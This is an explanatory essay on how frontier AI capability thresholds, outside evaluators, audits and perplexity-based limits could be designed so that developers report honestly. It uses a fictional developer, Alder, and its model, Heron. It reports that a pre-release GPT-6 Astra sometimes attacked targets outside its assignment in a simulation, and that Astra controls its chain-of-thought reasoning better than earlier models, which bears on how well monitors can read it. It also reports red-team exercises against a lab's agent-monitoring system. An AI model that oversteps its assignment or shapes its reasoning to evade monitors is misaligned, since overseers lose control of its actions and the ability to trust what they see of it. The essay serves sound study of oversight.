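Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about their unreleased models. A report on how a company automates its research might reveal which methods work, and competitors could copy them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With gaps that small, even a hint about which methods to pursue could be valuable. Such disclosures could also speed up AI development, which many supporters of disclosure want to slow down.

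Publishing details could also help attackers. An announcement that Heron can break into well-protected networks would show thieves that it is worth stealing, possibly before Alder had finished securing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warns of premature publication, for example by an independent researcher who posts details of a dangerous hacking ability. It also warns that a company might not alert the authorities for fear of leaking trade secrets or facing regulatory liability.

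Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the cost of complying with disclosure mandates weighs most heavily on start-ups, which have few lawyers, and that some mandates may be unconstitutional. The objection about start-ups has little force against a rule that applies only once training costs reach $100 million a year.

The arguments about secrets and security are much stronger against publication than against confidential reports to a government. Someone could still leak or steal a confidential report, but that risk is smaller, and a regulator can reduce it by asking for less technical detail. Alder can tell the regulator that Heron exists, what it scored on the biology test and how many employees use it without explaining how it was trained.

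But the public then depends on the government to act on what it learns. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Former officials also said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which led critics to worry about political influence over the centre's findings. An annual public report, like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would at least show how far the industry had automated its research, but because it would combine the companies' figures, it wouldn't reveal which company was withholding its strongest model.

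## Does measurement by outsiders solve the problem?

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to prefer a particular result, but they can measure only what the developer's access allows. Suppose Alder invites an evaluator called Cedar (also fictional) to give Heron the biology test. Cedar doesn't sell Heron, so it has no reason to stop at 41, and its staff may know ways of raising the score that Alder's testers missed. But if Alder gives Cedar only the version that refuses dangerous questions, and only for three days, Cedar may also get 41, which would be as misleading as before but more widely believed.

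METR's early work had this weakness. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4, from when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center. The testers couldn't yet judge the launched model reliably because they still needed to test the final version and do their own fine-tuning. METR called its early work with companies informal pilots and wanted formal commitments on access.

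Access has improved since then. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. Short visits can also be productive. METR's *Updates* page records two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

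### The UK government's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Broadly, it found both very capable at cyberattacks. This was consistent with Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back and OpenAI's Critical classification of Astra.

According to The Next Web, the institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. This alarming result is mainly evidence about how Astra behaves, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do. The findings also came out on September 28, almost four weeks after OpenAI classified the model.

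Neither evaluation contradicted the developer, but both companies had already said that their models were dangerous. An outside test is most useful when a developer says that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic, for example, said that its models were below CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the institute's findings on hacking couldn't show whether that was right.

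### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work at the company as embedded evaluators. They have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

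METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

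OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

An investigation that METR began at Anthropic before this arrangement shows how much access can matter. For 11 weeks, from August to October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that their benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the models behind the acceleration included three unreleased ones that Anthropic had trained since the summer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue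 that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

The investigation also led to a disagreement about classification. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it seemed that the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research had already been crossed. Anthropic had classified its models as below the threshold, but that month it told US regulators that the company itself had met it, which was fairly close to Cotra's view.

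METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. In February, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. Someone who read only Anthropic's report couldn't have known that its conclusion had better support than the report gave.

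### How independent is an embedded evaluator?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably afford to pay to use the models. Losing access would be a bigger problem, because METR can't study unreleased models without it.

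The team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but Krell replies that those examiners come in teams, rotate, and have decades of practice. His objection is a good one if people treat METR's presence as a guarantee that nothing has been missed. But six people can still check a particular claim, such as a rule-out, if they can choose which one.

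A harder problem is that the public can't see everything METR saw. In the November report, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Relying on METR's judgement is better than relying on Anthropic's, since METR has no product to sell, but readers can't check that judgement against the redacted findings.

### Audits, registers and a state evaluation centre

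These arrangements are voluntary. State governments are trying three ways to make outside scrutiny more dependable.

The Paypers reports that Illinois's yearly audits, due from 2028, will check safety compliance. An auditor could therefore find that Alder followed its framework perfectly even if the framework contains an easy test and a high threshold. The auditor would catch Alder if it promised to test Heron with search tools and didn't. Also, if Alder releases a model every four months, three models could reach customers between audits. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate in September would have required independent evaluations every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

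California's AB 1405 is a bill to set up a state register of AI auditors. A register can help developers find an auditor and help the public see who is in the business, but it doesn't by itself give auditors access to a model or make a lenient auditor stricter.

New York has launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. It will test advanced AI systems and help the state office that administers the RAISE Act to review companies' frameworks. Because the centre isn't looking for work from Alder, it has less reason to please the company than a hired auditor does. It could buy access to Heron like any customer, but it would need Alder's help or a legal power to demand access to test the version that seldom refuses.

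All three approaches need skilled people who don't depend on the companies, and few such people exist. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, concludes that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an evaluator who might later want a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

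### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would create a national system of evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each large developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on their conclusions. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

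The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could do so.

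These limits are much stricter than most companies' capability thresholds. A score of 63 probably wouldn't indicate an imminent risk of mass casualties, so Cedar wouldn't have to notify the department. If Cedar found something worse on the third day of a 30-day assessment, the 72-hour period reportedly wouldn't start until day 30.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), on which Anthropic based the bill, had described a broader range of options in June. Evaluators would see unredacted reports, test the most capable models, question the developer and publish a review. One option was to let a government agency act if an evaluator had too little time or access, for example by barring the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. Press accounts of the October draft say the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk. If those accounts are right,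 Alder could give Cedar only three days and still release Heron, though it might face other penalties.

The draft would also override state rules on outside audits, public risk disclosures and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Illinois's audits might then never begin. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The rival bill would have Congress's own auditors report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that Anthropic's draft is clearly better than no federal law, because it would replace so much state law. His doubt seems right for audits in particular, unless the final text guarantees evaluators the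 access described in June.

### When does a paid evaluator have reason to look hard?

The ban on tying pay to conclusions stops Alder from offering Cedar a bonus for a rule-out, but it doesn't give Cedar a reason to do a thorough job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study what would.

In their model, the government licenses private regulators, and every AI company must work with one. A regulator first decides whether to be thorough, which costs it 1, or careless, which costs nothing. In their main example, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless regulator never does. Each company sees which kind of regulator it has, then decides whether to skip safety work to develop faster.

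The government can't observe a regulator's quality directly, so it has to base payment on results. Under a "bounty" scheme, it pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" scheme, it pays unless it discovers that the regulator let an unsafe company through. The table shows what a regulator earns for each company if the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
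|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row shows why bounties fail. A thorough regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its costs. Regulators then learn to be careless, and the companies go back to cutting corners on safety. The vigilant scheme pays thorough regulators for deterring unsafe behavior.

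For companies that respond to thoroughness, the vigilant payment g has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where r_l and r_h are the profits of careless and thorough regulators before the payment, and p_l is the chance that a careless one catches an unsafe company. With the figures above, g must be more than 1. If careless regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to be more than 1.33, because carelessness would lead to a lost payment less often.

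The scheme has flaws even in the model. Once companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so some regulators become complacent. If detection is too good, companies become cautious even where society would prefer them to take the risk. Bova and colleagues find that, with a suitable payment, a detection rate of about 60% gives the best balance.

The draft bill seems to allow a flat fee, which doesn't improve quality in this model because a careless regulator receives the same fee and keeps more of it. In practice, a flat fee may reduce quality. Suppose Cedar and a competitor both charge $500,000, and Cedar finds 63 after three weeks while the competitor finds 41 after two days. Neither fee depends on the result, but Alder can hire the competitor next year. Anthropic's June framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators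 and assign good ones to developers at random, which would remove Alder's choice. Cedar would have a stronger reason to be thorough if it also had to return its fee when someone later showed that it had missed a dangerous capability.

The comparison with Bova and colleagues' model is imperfect, though. The companies in the model can respond to a strict regulator by becoming safe, whereas Heron will still be able to score 63 however strict Cedar is. Alder can, however, change how honestly it tests and reports. The vigilant scheme also relies on a government that can discover what the evaluator missed, so it can't replace public testers. The US federal centre that tests models does so by voluntary agreement. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a draft bill from June that would give the centre a legal basis and $100 million a year.

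### Checks that need no test

An employee who knows that Heron scored 63 can reveal it without access to the model. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report violations of the law or catastrophic risks that pose a substantial danger to public safety, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. Anthropic's June framework would also require anonymous internal reporting channels and forbid contracts that stop employees from reporting to the authorities.

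The protection works by raising p, the chance of discovery in the fourth section's formula. Suppose each person who knows the score has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If two people know, there is about a 10% chance that someone reports it, and Alder hides the result unless it fears a reputational loss of more than about $307 million. If ten people know, the chance is about 40%, and the figure falls to about $74 million. Alder could respond by telling fewer people, but its safety staff need the results to do their work.

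Penalties for false statements make what a whistleblower knows more useful. If Alder publishes a score of 41 and an employee produces a record showing 63, a court can compare the two without deciding how dangerous Heron is. An employee can also reveal that a manager told the testers to stop early. Neither penalties nor whistleblowers help much if Alder never ran the harder test and nobody discussed it, because then there is no hidden result to report and perhaps no lie.

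### Will a developer shut out a critic?

A developer that expects a hostile report can give the evaluator less time, a weaker version of the model, or no access. Evaluators who foresee this may soften their criticism to keep their access, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than restricted access.

METR's experience at Anthropic is some evidence against the worry. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in May and received more access in October. But METR had agreed that the risk was very low. A company may treat an evaluator quite differently if the evaluator tells it to withdraw a profitable model, and no law yet requires Anthropic to keep giving METR this much access.

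Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. A rule giving every evaluator full access would make theft easier. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic sometimes shares these details after an internal review.

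Legislators can penalize developers for refusing access. The EU can already fine a provider that denies the Commission access to a model. In the United States, a bill proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit to testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a law would stop a developer from turning the tester away, but officials would still have to notice if the developer supplied a poor version of the model or answered questions slowly.

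An easier protection is to let evaluators publish the test conditions whatever the result. If Cedar can report that Alder gave it three days with a version that refuses most biology questions, a score of 41 won't reassure a careful reader, and Alder will gain little from restricting the test.

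## Could one shared measure of capability set the threshold for everyone?

A single measure would let outsiders compare developers directly, but every candidate so far is a poor guide to danger, easy to manipulate, or hard to check. Companies set their own thresholds and choose most of their own tests. An evaluator who gets a biology score of 63 at Alder can't easily tell whether that is more alarming than a High classification at OpenAI.

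In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set common safety limits. In September he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

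### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on for all n tokens.

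Suppose Heron is given the text "She turned the key and the", which continues "door swung open". Heron assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "door", 0.25 to "swung" and 0.8 to "open", each given the words before it. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is Heron's log-perplexity on the three tokens. If a better version of Heron assigned 0.4 to "swung" instead, the average would fall to 0.61.

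Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.77 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2, which means Heron's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0, but no model can achieve this on real text, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

Developers run the test on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

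### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measures its base models, which have finished pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on a huge body of text) but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The table combines the main figures from Pachocki's post with details from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The percentages assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which is standard.

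| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
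| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further large changes, not yet known |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but it doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

This is a good argument for having some general measure. A virology test can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test, whereas a large fall in log-perplexity would at least give developers a reason to look for one. Pachocki also expects the measure to last. Log-perplexity applies to GPT-2 and GPT-4 alike, while most modern benchmarks would be pointless for GPT-2, and models had mostly mastered GPT-2's benchmarks by the time of GPT-4. But a regulator can't tell from a score of 0.69 whether to require better biology filters or better protection against hacking.

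### A limit without a number

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they won't cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Once developers had met that condition, they would agree on a new limit and condition. His example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has already found that Astra can control that reasoning better than its predecessor could.

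He thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would improve as fast.

Suppose developers agreed on a log-perplexity limit of 0.70, and Heron's fell from 0.74 in March to 0.71 in May. Alder would know before training finished that Heron was close to the limit, and it could pause while it improved its monitoring. Alder couldn't easily avoid finding out, because its engineers already track log-perplexity to see whether training is going well. Such a limit would remove most of the temptation not to test, though Alder might still be tempted to make Heron look worse than it is.

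But OpenAI has not proposed 0.70 or any other figure. Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). In a follow-up post on November 30, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the condition for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post still doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

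### What OpenAI gave away, and what it might gain

Frontier developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. OpenAI says that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors can now see how quickly OpenAI's pretraining has improved and roughly what score OpenAI expects to reach next. They also know that its progress accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly because of automation. A company that had given up on improving its own pretraining might decide to try again after seeing this.

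Competitors learn much less from the figures about how to achieve such scores. A competitor that knows a score of 0.76 is possible still has to find the methods, and it can't tell exactly how its own models compare unless it can test them on the same code.

OpenAI could also benefit. The figures show investors its progress, and a common standard would protect it from losing ground whenever it is cautious. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. If every developer had to stop at the same score, caution would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

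OpenAI still disclosed more than the law required, and it gave competitors information they didn't have. But no duty depended on the score at the time, so K, the cost of any resulting duties in the earlier formula, was zero. The announcement brought only some benefit B and some loss to competitors. If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, a company whose model reached 0.69 would have a reason to report 0.71 that OpenAI didn't have in November.

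### Can two companies compare their scores?

Pachocki says one weakness of the measure is that it is hard to compare between labs, because developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. Mint's *Explained* quotes his hope that labs can find ways to compare base models if they commit to transparency.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, are another obstacle. In his notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, Lambert warns that changing the size of a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses, can be enough to reduce perplexity. Suppose Heron and a rival model both give the word "unlocked" a probability of 0.25. Heron treats it as one token, so its log-perplexity is 1.39. The rival splits it into "un" and "locked" and gives each a probability of 0.5, so its log-perplexity, averaged over the two tokens, is 0.69. The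 two predictions are equally good, but the rival's score is half of Heron's.

Under a safety limit, Alder would want the higher score, so it could switch to longer tokens. Testers can prevent this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. "Unlocked" has eight letters, so both models would then score 0.17 per character.

The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI's models may do unusually well on the company's own code if they trained on other code by the same programmers. If everyone used OpenAI's code for the measurement, another company's model could look weaker than it is, and OpenAI would reach the limit first. A company that wanted a worse score could also leave similar code out of its training data, though this would probably make its product worse at programming.

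Alder could also use a cruder trick and alter Heron's output so that every correct token received half its usual probability. Heron's log-perplexity would rise by 0.69, from 0.77 to 1.46, but Heron could still rank the possible tokens in the same order and be just as useful. A reported log-perplexity, like a biology score, therefore shows only that the model can predict at least this well.

An evaluator could catch such tricks by running the base model on text the developer had never seen. But companies rarely give outsiders their base models, and OpenAI's test data is private, so for now outsiders have to trust OpenAI's figures.

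Microsoft's response suggests that companies can cooperate on a shared measure. Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the dataset OpenAI uses, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. To run that test, either OpenAI must have shared its data with Microsoft or Microsoft must have given OpenAI access to its model. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and direct competitors may be less willing to share either. A neutral body that held the dataset and tested every company's model would avoid this problem.

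### What the score misses

Log-perplexity doesn't register improvements from reasoning. Pachocki says so himself: chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Over the same period, the score on a combined index of benchmarks rose from 125.8 to 152.0, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's score (lower is better), OpenAI might have released GPT-5.2 without crossing it.

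Part of that flat stretch may be a measurement error. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the graph would understate the later models' progress.

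Pachocki's defence is that pretraining creates abilities and later training only draws them out. If so, a limit on the base model would restrict everything developers build from it. But the years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggest that developers can draw out a great deal from a base model that has hardly changed. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to put more effort into later training, where log-perplexity would miss the gains. Developers would have to lower the pretraining limit as later training improved, or combine log-perplexity with another measure, as OpenAI proposes.

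It is also unclear how far apart successive limits should be, because nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Suppose a model improves from 0.70 to 0.68. That eliminates a fifth of its avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a twentieth if the minimum is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

A lower score doesn't even guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), which came out ten months before the proposal, shows mathematically that perplexity won't always favour the more accurate of two models. For example, suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions:

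- The first gets nine right, giving each correct answer a probability of 0.9. On the tenth, it is almost certain of the wrong answer and gives the right one only 0.001.
- The second gets eight right, giving each correct answer 0.8. On the other two, it gives the right answer 0.4.

The first model is more accurate but has a worse log-perplexity (0.79, compared with 0.36 for the second) because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Such cases probably matter less when models are tested on millions of tokens and their scores differ widely than when two models fall on either side of 0.70.

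### Who has agreed?

Staff at METR welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus was less sure perplexity was exactly the right measure for slowing development, but thought it much better than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

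Mowshowitz considers the figures highly useful despite two "obvious issues": they measure only pretraining, and scores vary with tokenizers and data. He calls on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and suggests that the figures needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. Publishing them this way is a sensible first step for transparency, but it wouldn't be enough for a common limit, because a limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company.

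Among developers, Microsoft has shown the most support. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, supported the effort but said that labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Supporting the idea is also easier than accepting a limit that has no number yet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no developer that had agreed to the proposal when OpenAI announced it.

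Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. Nathan Calvin of Encode suspects, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent perplexity scores. If he is right, Anthropic could publish them without measuring anything new.

### Five measures compared

Developers and regulators could also base a common threshold on training compute or revenue, as existing laws largely do. Other options are a combined benchmark index or tests of dangerous abilities.

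| Measure | How closely it tracks risk | How a developer could manipulate it | How outsiders could check it | What publication gives away to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | Moderately: tracks general ability from pretraining but misses later gains | Change the tokenizer, the data or the output probabilities | Run the base model on new text, which needs special access | The pace of progress in pretraining |
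| Training compute | Loosely: misses better methods | Leave out failed runs or the production of artificial data | Inspect data-centre records | The scale of training |
| Revenue | Hardly at all | Delay sales or move them between companies | Read audited accounts | Little, if the company already publishes accounts |
| Combined benchmark index | Moderately: covers reasoning but mixes harmless and dangerous skills | Use a weak set-up or choose favourable tests | Rerun public tests once the model is on sale | Little for a released model; more for a secret one |
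| Tests of dangerous abilities | Most closely, for the dangers they cover | Put little effort into elicitation | Test a version that seldom refuses, which needs special access | Little about how to build the model, though details may help attackers |

Log-perplexity is clearly a better measure than compute when a developer finds a better training method. In an earlier example, Alder built an equally capable version of Heron with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to count as a frontier model in California. If the saving in compute came from better pretraining, Heron's log-perplexity would still be low. But neither measure would reliably catch a small model whose ability comes from reasoning, such as o1-mini. Publishing both figures would also hurt Alder more than publishing either one, because rivals could then work out how efficient its training was.

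A combined index would reflect many of the gains from reasoning, but its scores are imprecise. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0). A threshold of 153 would separate the two models even though their ranges largely overlap.

Tests of dangerous abilities are still the best basis for choosing safeguards, since only they can show whether Alder needs biology filters. Log-perplexity is more useful for deciding which models need those tests. Koessler and colleagues suggested using compute for this purpose, and a regulator could require testing when a model passes a threshold for either compute or log-perplexity. It could add a benchmark index to catch gains from later training. A developer that kept its index score low would risk losing customers, who use the same benchmarks to choose a model. That pressure is weaker before release,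 when the developer can keep the model's scores private.

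## How can thresholds be designed so that honest reporting pays?

Several changes to a threshold can together make honest reporting worthwhile for a developer. The main ones are a compulsory test, outside rechecks, a serious fine and the same duties for competitors. No single change is enough, because a developer that loses one way of avoiding a duty usually has another.

The evidence is limited. Researchers have studied two of the relevant ideas with real data, but only from French labour law and US environmental enforcement. The other ideas rest on argument, comparisons with other industries and the few AI cases described earlier.

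### Steps and slopes

Alder's threshold of 60 is a notch, a point at which the cost of compliance jumps. Compliance costs Alder nothing at 59 and $50 million in safeguards and delay at 60. Economists study notches by looking for bunching, an unusual number of people or companies just on the cheaper side of the threshold.

France, for example, requires companies with 50 or more employees to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering French companies from 1995 to 2007. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it spiked at 49 employees and dropped sharply at 50. Companies just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some were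 limiting their growth to avoid the extra duties.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the shape of this distribution. Hiring the 50th worker adds a cost of about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and each further worker adds 2.3% of a wage. In their model, a company that crosses the threshold goes straight to about 59 employees, because a size in between isn't worth the extra cost. They put the total loss at 3.4% of French GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

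But many of those companies may have had 50 or more employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated company sizes from the payroll records that employers file for each worker, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees tended to leave out one, those with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on.

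Understating the number of employees on a tax return was safe, because it didn't affect the tax bill and inspectors had little reason to check it. It was also useful, because in practice the works council duty depended on the declared number. The share of companies with an active works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting explains their results, because workers have contracts and pension rights and are therefore hard to hide. Companies near the threshold also invested more per worker, which suggests a real response, though understating the number of workers could produce the same pattern. They also found a weaker break at 50 in payroll data, and say their cost estimate holds there because it depends mainly on the number of larger companies. Askenazy and colleagues reply, in effect,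 that such estimates assume companies above the threshold obey the law, which many don't.

For AI, misreporting is more worrying than really staying below a threshold. Employees leave payroll records that a researcher can count years later, and companies still got away with declaring the wrong number. Heron's ability leaves no such record, and its score depends on how hard the testers try. Alder also gives up less by misreporting. A company that really stays at 49 employees loses output, while Alder can end the test early, get a score of 41 instead of 63, and still sell the same model.

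A rule-maker can replace the notch with a slope. Suppose the duties start at a score of 50 and cost Alder $2.5 million for each point above that, up to $50 million at 70. Lowering Heron's score from 63 to 59 would then save Alder $10 million, rather than the $50 million it saves under the notch, and that may not be worth the risk.

A slope does much less to deter large understatements. Reporting 41 instead of 63 would still save Alder $32.5 million. Safeguards also tend to be hard to introduce gradually, since a partial biology filter may stop nobody. A few smaller steps are more practical, such as monitoring at 50, filters at 60 and tighter protection of the weights at 70.

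### A low line for reports

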